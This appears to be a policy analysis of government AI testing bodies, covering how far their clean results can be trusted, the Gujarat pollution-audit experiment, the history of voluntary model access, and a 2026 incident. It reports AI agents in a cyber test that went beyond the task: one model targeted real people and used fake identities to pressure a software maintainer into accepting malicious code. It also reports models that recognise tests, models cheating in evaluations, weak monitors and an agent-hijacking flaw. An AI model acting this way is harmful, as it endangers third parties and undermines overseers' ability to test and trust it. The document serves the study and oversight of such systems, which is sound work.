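| Reports that come late or never | The developer needed time for a fix, or the details would help attackers | A public list of every model tested, with dates |
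| Topics that the tester never covers | It lacks the expertise, or thinks the risk is small | A test plan written before the tester asks for access, and published later |
| Developers' edits to reports | They corrected mistakes or removed trade secrets | Drafts and requested changes, kept for an independent reviewer |
| Milder treatment of firms that grant access | Their models really are safer | The same tests and the same wording for every firm |

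Publication delays tell outsiders more when they can compare them. For example, a tester might publish good results after two weeks and bad ones after three months. That difference is reasonable if developers needed most of the extra time to fix the flaws, but the tester should explain it if the fixes took only a week.

Comparing how a tester treats different firms is probably the most useful check, but it is easy to misread. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and it has named the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in a published comparison of cyber abilities. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so naming these two is not evidence of favouritism. A fairer check would be whether AISI names a partner's model as readily when the results are equally bad. Even this check would not detect a tester that was equally lenient with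 every firm.

Softened wording is harder to detect when nobody has defined in advance what counts as a serious result. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds among the gaps in the UK's arrangements. If a model doubled novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task and the tester called this "a moderate increase", readers could not tell without an agreed threshold whether the tester was being careful or polite.

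## What is a clean result worth if the tester never fails a model?

Outsiders often get only a clean result from a test, meaning a report or silence that they interpret as "no serious problem found". How much this should reassure them depends on what the tester would have published if the model had been dangerous, which they usually have to guess.

### The arithmetic of a pass

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the point exact. Let p be the chance, before any test, that a model is dangerous. Let d be the share of dangerous models that the tester publicly fails, and f the share of safe models that it publicly fails by mistake. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is

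p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose 10% of models are dangerous (p), and a strict tester publicly fails 80% of dangerous models (d) and 5% of safe ones (f). A clean result then lowers the risk that a model is dangerous to (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.02/0.875, or about 2.3%. If the tester suppresses half its failures, d falls to 40% and f to 2.5%, and the risk after a clean result is 0.06/0.9375, or 6.4%. If the tester never fails a model, d and f are both zero and the risk stays at 10%. The table applies these rates to 2,000 models, of which 200 are dangerous.

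| Tester | Dangerous models with a clean result | Safe models with a clean result | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes every failure | 40 of 200 | 1,710 of 1,800 | 2.3% |
| Suppresses half its failures | 120 of 200 | 1,755 of 1,800 | 6.4% |
| Never fails a model | 200 of 200 | 1,800 of 1,800 | 10% |

A tester that failed models at random would also tell outsiders nothing, however strict it was, because the formula returns p whenever d equals f.

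Suppressing failures makes a pass worth much less, but a published failure is as believable as before. The strict tester fails 250 models, of which 160 (64%) are dangerous. The tester that suppresses half its failures publishes 125, of which 80 (also 64%) are dangerous. Developers of safe models lose the most. Readers who don't know about the suppression are worse off than those who do, because they will think a model that passed has a 2.3% chance of being dangerous when the chance is nearly three times that.

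A tester may also be silent about a model because it never examined the model. Suppose the strict tester examines only half of all models and nobody knows which half. It then publicly fails 40% of dangerous models instead of 80%, and 2.5% of safe ones instead of 5%. Its silence about a model therefore leaves the risk at 6.4%, the same as if it had suppressed half its failures. A public list of the models it had tested would fix this and would hardly burden anyone.

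Outsiders can also work out how long a tester can go without failing a model before they should become suspicious. With these numbers, the strict tester fails one model in eight. The chance that it fails none of the first 10 is about 26% (0.875^10), so a short record without failures means little. For the first 30, the chance is under 2%. If there are still no reported failures by then, either the models are safer than outsiders had assumed or the tester is withholding failures, and outsiders cannot tell which from the record alone.

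### What the institutes say their results mean

AISI's founding paper ruled out pass/fail tests, so a clean result is not strictly a pass. techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, told its members that AISI intended its evaluations as early warnings and described itself as a "supplementary layer of oversight". AISI would publish selected results but keep the details of its methods confidential to stop developers from gaming the tests. AISI has called model evaluation "a new and rapidly evolving science", which is a fair reason not to certify models.

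AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows this policy in practice. The institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately planted any way in. Both Astra models solved it, and AISI called it its hardest cyber range to date. AISI had the models' cyber safeguards switched off, and it warns that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform in public use. The abstract gives no verdict on either Astra model and no advice about release. AISI published the report on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

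This result is alarming, and AISI published it. But readers can't learn from it whether the safeguards on the public version are good enough, given what the model can do without them.

Neither AISI nor its American counterpart appears to have ever publicly advised a developer against releasing a model. For AISI this is weak evidence of leniency, because it has disclaimed responsibility for release decisions since it was founded. But it does mean that the absence of an objection can't be taken as approval. On the question of release, a tester that would not publicly object to any model is equivalent to the tester in the table's bottom row.

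The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, is much harsher. It spoke to dozens of people who work on evaluations and to experts on safety in other industries, and concluded that such tests cannot establish that a model is safe. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), it gives several reasons:

- Developers can train a model on the test questions, or choose the tests that suit it.
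- Small changes made after the test can undo a model's safety features, which exposes testers to a "bait-and-switch".
- A model's safety depends on the product built on it and the people using it, which a laboratory test leaves out.

These are good reasons for AISI not to issue certificates. The Ada Lovelace Institute goes on to argue, by comparison with drug regulation, that evaluation is "meaningless" without the power to block a release. That seems too strong. Customers and legislators would still learn something from a public failure, even if the tester could do nothing about it, and a private failure may lead the developer to fix the model. But a tester that can't block a release can't give people the assurance they get from a medicine on a pharmacy shelf, where they know a regulator might have refused an unsafe drug.

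### How developers cite the tests

AISI's disclaimers matter only if they reach the people who hear about its tests, and many of those people hear about the tests from developers. Developers usually describe them in a system card, the technical report that a company publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives AISI two sections, one on the model's alignment and another on how easily a monitor can catch it misbehaving. Apollo Research, the private evaluator, also has a section.

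A developer will sometimes publish an adverse finding about its own flagship model on launch day. According to Forkast, a news site, OpenAI's card covered AISI's findings on simulated supply-chain attacks, in which Astra had created fake identities and pushed malware into software repositories.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, instead called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and supported the claim with a clean result from the company's own test. The test measured whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, had attacked beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for Astra. AISI's findings on alignment begin on page 41 of the system card.

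A model that misbehaves rarely can also score 0% if the test made too few attempts to catch it. Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended the system card to say that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which tests it had built after training the model. This is useful because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training. These corrections deserve credit, though far fewer people read a system card's change log than a launch post.

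A government tester's name may reassure readers in the same way. Someone who learns that AISI examined a model before the company released it could easily infer that AISI was satisfied, even if AISI never said so.

### When a private warning leads to a fix

Supporters of the goodwill argument can fairly reply that a private warning still protects the public if the developer acts on it. Suppose the strict tester publishes nothing, but developers repair every dangerous model it identifies. Of the 200 dangerous models, 160 become safe and 40 remain, so 2% of the 2,000 models are dangerous on release. This is slightly lower than the 2.3% risk after a clean result from the strict tester, and it applies to every model tested, including those a public tester would have failed.

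But outsiders cannot tell this case from worse ones, because the tester is silent in all of them. If developers repaired only half of the dangerous models that the tester identified, 120 dangerous models would remain and the risk would be 6%. If they ignored every warning, the risk would be 10%.

SecureBio, a private evaluator of biological risks, recently showed how a tester can make such a fix visible. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help someone evade the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. SecureBio gained access on 26 October. It tested a version without the biological classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests, so only the model's own training could make it refuse. The new model refused 2.1% of requests in this set-up, while earlier OpenAI models had refused all of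 them.

SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. With the classifiers off, the model now refused 100% of the requests. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published a summary that included all these dates on 2 December.

The 2.1% figure overstates how dangerous the flaw was, because every version with full production safeguards had refused the task throughout. The flaw still mattered, as SecureBio explains, because attackers may get past the classifiers and OpenAI may turn them off for trusted users. The 100% figure may also overstate how broad the repair was. Rerunning the same benchmark shows that the model now refuses those requests, but a developer could achieve this without making the model more cautious about similar ones. Testing the model on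 requests the developer had never seen would be a better check.

Even so, an outsider can learn far more from this account than from a statement that the tester and the company "worked closely together", because it describes what was wrong, when the developer knew and what the tester found when it looked again.

AISI could not always publish so much detail, since some of its findings would help attackers, but it could publish how many problems it found and how many were fixed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention the dozens of vulnerabilities it has found, but not how many the developers fixed. Suppose two testers each report 40 serious problems, and developers fix 36 of the first tester's before release but only 12 of the second's. If the testers published only the totals, readers couldn't tell that developers mostly ignored the second one.

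To credit private warnings, an outsider would need at least these figures for each period:

- how many models the tester examined, including those in which it found nothing
- how many problems it found, by severity, using definitions set in advance
- how many the developer fixed before release, and how many of those fixes the tester checked on the version that the public received
- how many remained open at release, and why the developer accepted them

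Without the severity grades, a tester could improve its record by reporting forty trivial flaws or by splitting one serious flaw into five. The tester could publish all of these figures without naming a company, although there are so few frontier developers that readers might soon work out which one a figure refers to. The tester would also need its agreements to allow publication.

### The Gujarat experiment

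Testers in other industries have faced much the same temptation to issue passes, and economists have tested a remedy. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported a two-year randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, but each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors could lose their licence for filing false reports, yet the market rewarded leniency. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

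The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
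- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the rechecks earned more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of airborne particle readings exceeded the legal limit, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the rechecked readings.

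These figures are a real example of a nearly worthless pass. Even if every violation the auditors reported was genuine, 52 of the 93 clean readings in every hundred must have been wrong. A clean report therefore lowered the chance of a violation from 59% to 56% at best.

The new system made auditors much more honest. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit, and the reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported higher pollution at plants under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. In response, plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

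Some false reporting continued. In the reformed group, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecked ones. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, but they argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, rechecks alone would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to be rehired.

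| Feature in Gujarat | Does a government AI tester have it? |
|---|---|
| The plant could not choose or dismiss its auditor | No: a developer does not hire the tester, but can refuse it |
| A central pool paid the auditor | Yes: public money pays for the tests |
| An independent team rechecked a random sample | Apparently not as a routine |
| Auditors earned more for accuracy | No |
| A regulator could punish violations | No |

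Public funding removes less of the conflict of interest than it may seem to. Gujarat auditors skewed their reports in the plants' favor to get the next year's fee, and a tester that relies on voluntary access could do the same for a developer to get access to its next model. If developers could choose among several testers, they could also pick the most lenient one, as the Gujarat plants could.

Rechecking looks like the easiest feature to copy. A second team could rerun a random fifth of AISI's tests and compare the results. Other institutes and evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, which would make this simpler. But the second team would need access to the same version of the model and a standard to judge it by. The Gujarat rechecks could expose a false report because everyone measured against the same numerical limit.

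The last row of the table limits the comparison most. Gujarat's regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment, so an honest audit could lead to a serious penalty for a polluter. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Honest reports about AI models might change developers' behaviour less, at least until a bad report has consequences for them.

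### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a dangerous model behaves as badly in the test as it would in use. But models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model often recognised tests (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). According to Forkast, Apollo Research later found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

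OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The two models scored about the same on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

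A model could recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. But suppose that dangerous models recognised the strict tester's tests and behaved well in half the cases where it would otherwise have caught them. The tester would then fail 40% of dangerous models instead of 80%, while still failing 5% of safe ones, and the risk after a clean result would rise from 2.3% to about 6.6%. That is slightly worse than if the tester had suppressed half its failures, and neither independence nor legal powers would by themselves bring the risk back down.

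## How much access have voluntary agreements delivered?

Developers have given government testers far more access since 2023, although no law required it. The early promises were vague, and most companies were slow to keep them. By 2026 the American centre had completed dozens of evaluations, often on models with their safeguards removed. Outsiders can follow this growth reasonably well but know much less about what the testers found.

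### The promises of 2023

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would offer UK researchers early access to new models, as Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. More companies, including Amazon Web Services, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI, took part in the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November.

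Official documents differ on what participants agreed to at the summit. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's record of the session on testing, says that participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models and shared an "ambition" to do so. No company promised to hand over a particular model, by a particular date or for a set number of days. The UK government's summary of the whole summit uses firmer language, saying that countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of models before release.

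The testing statement also gave governments a role in ensuring external evaluation of models "developed within their countries". An American developer could take this to mean that the US government should be its main tester, with AISI at most a partner. The wording was loose enough that a company could withhold a model from AISI without clearly breaking its commitment.

### Slow delivery in 2024

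Most of the companies withheld their models at first. In spring 2024 the news site Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models with AISI before releasing them, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Only Google DeepMind, based in London, had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without a pre-release test by AISI.

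The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in May 2024 that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the access AISI had requested. The institute too cited recent press reports, so this was probably not independent confirmation. It also listed Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as the companies that had promised access, omitting Meta. Six months after Bletchley, outsiders could not easily tell which companies had promised what.

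The delay may have reflected practical difficulties rather than bad faith. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calling pre-deployment testing "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". AISI was only a few months old, and companies had to find a secure way to share models they were still changing. Haven writes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given AISI access by June 2024. OpenAI had shared released models, but it was unclear whether it had shared any before launch.

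Even then the access may have been shallow. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that AISI could usually only send prompts through a programming interface, without access to the training data. That June AISI tested a near-final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* guessed that AISI had probably received the shallowest kind of access, because Anthropic had not mentioned anything deeper. The post contrasted this with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

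The UK House of Commons science committee asked the government to name the models AISI had tested before release, summarise the findings, and disclose any changes that developers had made or refused to make. It also asked for the names of any companies that had denied access and their reasons, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The government replied that AISI was working with multiple developers but that many of the details were commercially sensitive and could not be published, according to the lawyer Tom Whittaker's summary in *Governance of AI*. The law firm Wiggin noted from the same reply that the government was still trying to secure access agreements.

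In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in October 2025, the minister for AI said that AISI had tested more than 30 models from leading companies since November 2023 (Narayan, 2025). That is more than one model a month. But the total included tests both before and after release, and the answer did not separate them. A model that AISI examined for three weeks before launch could count the same as one it bought access to like any other customer.

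### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The US AI Safety Institute, as the American centre was then called, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, described them as a framework for receiving major new models before and after release. Haven pointed out that the full text of the agreements was not public, and that the announcement did not specify which findings would require action or what would happen if a company ignored them.

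The agreements led to joint tests by the American and British institutes that autumn, first of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then of OpenAI's o1. The institutes gave each developer their findings before release. They published a technical report on Claude four weeks after its launch, and one on o1 about two weeks after o1's.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested Claude during what they call "a limited period of access". Staff first ran their tests on a practice set of tasks to find and fix faults in the set-up that might be holding the model back, then ran the full set. They warn that users would probably find further ways to improve the model's performance and get past its safeguards.

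The o1 test shows how a short testing window can make results hard to interpret. The version the institutes received had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, so they had to add ways for it to recover from errors. o1 succeeded on 36% of AISI's "apprentice" level cyber tasks, against 46% for the best older model, and on 50% of its software engineering tasks, against 67%. On the American institute's set of 40 public cyber challenges, o1 did better than the best older model, by 45% to 35%. The lower scores on AISI's tasks might mean that o1 was less capable at them, or only that the early version was faulty. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* acknowledges that a version better adapted to tools might have scored higher.

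AISI withheld its biology findings for both models, so the public could read only the American results on biology, which came from multiple-choice questions. There are good reasons not to publish a list of the dangerous biological tasks a model can do. The Claude report also included the usual disclaimer that its results were not a judgment on whether the model was safe.

### What AISI asked for and what it got

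By this time, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) had described the access the institute needed. The post gives a useful standard for judging what came later.

| What AISI wanted in 2024 | What developers are known to have given |
|---|---|
| A version of the model that does not refuse, and the ability to switch safeguards off | OpenAI gave AISI models without guardrails in 2025. Developers frequently do the same for the American centre. |
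| The ability to fine-tune the model | Unclear |
| Discussions with the company's experts, and its own test results | OpenAI shared internal policy guidance and monitoring models. Whether companies routinely share their own results is unclear. |
| Up to several weeks for the deepest tests | Less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5; May to August 2025 for OpenAI's biological safeguards |
| Guarantees that the company will not log the tests | Unclear, though the American agreements allow testing in classified settings |

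Developers have met the first request most fully. In 2024, testers were mostly limited to sending prompts. Between May and August 2025, CyberScoop reported, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models with the guardrails removed, and the internal material listed in the table. OpenAI described this as continuing work not tied to a single launch. By August 2026, AISI said that its cyber tests were run as standard with developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests, switched off. CyberScoop reported this after the incident in which AI agents attacked real targets.

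Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect attempts to get round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, government testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, and the company used the findings to improve the system. Repeated testing seems to suit safeguards better than a single test before launch, because attackers keep inventing new methods after release.

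Some of these findings led to quick repairs. In ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, government testers found flaws that they could combine with a known hijacking technique to take over another user's agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed two flaws within one business day, according to Whittaker in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. Anthropic changed the architecture of its safeguards. These examples are good evidence that companies act on some private warnings, but they come largely from the companies' own accounts, and companies have little reason to disclose warnings they ignored.

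Developers have been less consistent about time. AISI planned its tests in three tiers, with a worrying result in one leading to the next:

- Automated tests take a few days to run, and one to two weeks including checks and reporting.
- Tests that involve some manual work, such as developing new attacks, take another one to two weeks.
- Full red-teaming by experts and studies with human participants can take several weeks more.

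AISI saved time by designing its tests, and even drafting its reports, before a model arrived. Even so, it had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could do little more than the automated tests. A short window does the most harm when those tests find something alarming, because AISI would then want to begin the slower work. AISI considered testing an earlier, similar model and assuming that the results would carry over, but it did not yet know how similar the two models would have to be.

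### The American agreements of 2026

On 5 May 2026 the American centre, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Counting Anthropic and OpenAI, it then had agreements with five leading American developers. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from across government could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments.

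Classifying tests could make them more independent, because it hides the questions from developers and lets testers use secret information about real threats. But officials may then be unable to publish much of what they learn.

CAISI also renegotiated its two earlier agreements. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, identified these as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and said the changes reflected the Trump administration's priorities. NIST did not say in its announcement which terms had changed, so outsiders could not tell whether CAISI had gained or lost freedom to publish.

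The figure of 40 needs the same caution as AISI's 30. CAISI counted evaluations, while AISI counted models, and one model might go through several evaluations. The two totals may also overlap, because the institutes tested some models together. NIST did not list the 40 evaluations in its announcement, say how many had found a serious problem, or explain why some of the models remained unreleased. The developers might have held those models back because of CAISI's findings, or might not have finished them.

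### Thirty days, and a secret framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set out another voluntary scheme, for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence.

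Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days, or none, would not violate the order. A rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. By AISI's 2024 estimates, its first two tiers of testing would take two to four weeks if run one after the other. Fourteen days might therefore be enough for both if everything went quickly. Thirty would normally be enough, but would leave little time for the deepest tests. Ninety would probably have covered all three tiers. Better automation may have shortened the work since 2024, though more capable models also give testers more to examine.

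The order also shifted responsibility to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, which had only to consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST. In 2024 Haven had expected the US institute to share its results because NIST has a long tradition of public reporting. The NSA, an intelligence agency, has no such tradition. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" and makes access subject to nondisclosure requirements, but does not require anyone to publish the results.

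The administration completed the scheme by its August deadline, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that a White House official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the White House the previous week to discuss the details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The White House had still not released the document to the public by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

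### Did gentleness buy the access?

The growth in voluntary access is good evidence for the goodwill argument. In early 2024 only one leading developer was known to have given AISI a model before release. Two years later five had agreements with the American centre, and testers were routinely working with safeguards off. Legislators might have forced companies to hand over their models, but they would have found it hard to make OpenAI's engineers share unfinished safeguards and fix flaws overnight.

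But the participation condition allows for at least two explanations of growing access other than gentle treatment. Models became much better at hacking, which made the government's expertise more valuable to developers (a higher B). National security agencies were already helping to test o1 in 2024. Refusing also became riskier (a higher R) as Washington took more interest in AI and showed it was willing to intervene. Either change would have widened access even if testers had become no gentler. A fall in q, the chance that a tester publishes an adverse finding, would also have widened access. This is the explanation that should worry the public, and outsiders cannot rule it out because most of the results are private.

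The US government has disclosed less about its testing over time, which gives some reason for concern. In 2024 the US institute published technical reports on both models it had tested with AISI. In May 2026 it said it had done more than 40 evaluations but did not list them, and by August even the government's testing framework was secret. The models' growing danger could explain much of this secrecy, since a detailed report on hacking skills might help attackers. But it would not explain withholding the names of tested models that are already on sale.

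AISI's record suggests that a government tester can have deep access to a model and still publish what it finds. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which it kept from the public because of the model's hacking abilities. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Publishing was easy in this case, however, because Anthropic had already said publicly that Mythos was dangerous, and a report confirming its hacking skills would have supported the company's decision to withhold it. Testing Mythos also did not guarantee AISI access to later models. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest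 Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

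## Did critical findings cost the UK institute its access in 2026?

Most of the evidence suggests that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI because the US government wanted to examine new American models before Britain did. The timing alone would suggest that AISI was punished for publishing bad news, as the goodwill argument predicts. Four weeks before Anthropic withheld the model, the institute had reported that an earlier one, Mythos 5, acted against real people during a test.

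### The July incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. AISI was running a cyber evaluation, in which AI agents try to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts in total, and in ten of these an agent went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations on the open internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

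AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and published its report on 4 August. The report criticised AISI almost as heavily as Anthropic. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had no system for watching the tests as they ran, and in some attempts a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible to solve within the rules. AISI admitted it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

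This makes the report an imperfect test of whether developers punish testers for candour. Anthropic could point out that the tester's mistakes had contributed to its model's behaviour. AISI would also have struggled to keep the matter quiet, because the attack took place on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, where outsiders had already seen it. Anthropic had also just disclosed similar incidents itself. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had reported on 30 July that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests.

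Anthropic's first public reaction to AISI's report was friendly. The company called for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely and said it looked forward to working with AISI to learn more (quoted in Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

### A missing model and a White House request

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to approved partners only. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that AISI had not tested the model before release, and that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. The second claim can only be true of the period since regular testing began, because Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024 without a test by AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds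 access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the company had given similar American organisations access to the model.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies had released new models two days before Politico's story, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to those releases.

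AISI was meanwhile repairing its own systems. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations. It had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designed them, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. A Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), added that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to requests for comment. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, repeated the Telegraph's account, which attributed the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister.

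Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days, from Politico's story to the Telegraph's. But AISI had already missed its chance to test Mythos 5.1 before release when Politico's story ran, and 40 days passed between that model's launch and the reported reversal. The loss of access could have lasted even longer, because nobody has published the date of the White House's first request.

| Model | Released | Did AISI test it before release? | When AISI is known to have had it |
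|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | By 23 October |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | Before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not | By 23 October |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | Unclear |

### Was Anthropic punishing AISI?

There are reasons besides the date to suspect that Anthropic was punishing AISI. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions in AISI's report, so Anthropic had much more reason than OpenAI to resent the report. In the first week of September, Anthropic withheld its new model from AISI, while OpenAI released one that AISI had already tested. A company that wanted to punish a tester might well behave like this.

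The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because AISI publishes often. It published two other unwelcome posts in late July, on models cheating in its tests and on weaknesses in developers' internal monitors. Almost any refusal in early September would have come a few weeks after an unwelcome post, whatever the reason for the refusal.

Anthropic also kept working with AISI on the incident. On 31 August, the day before it launched Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it was conducting an in-depth analysis. In a later post on its own security incidents, it said it planned to examine the transcripts of AISI's tests as well. The organisations then agreed terms that let a few researchers on each side read the transcripts in full, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. The organisations published separate analyses on 23 October.

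This cooperation is only moderately good evidence of goodwill. Anthropic needed the transcripts from AISI's own tests to find out why its model had misbehaved, and a developer might cooperate for that reason even if it resented the tester.

AISI's access to newer models is better evidence of whether it was punished. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) presents AISI's results for eight models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. AISI ran all eight with their cyber filters off and could read their full reasoning. Anthropic had therefore given AISI this access to Mythos 5.1, the model it had supposedly withheld as a punishment, within 52 days of launching it.

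Anthropic may also have had a selfish reason for this, since a company recovering from an embarrassing report would want the public to see that its newer models did better. AISI placed each model in 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5.

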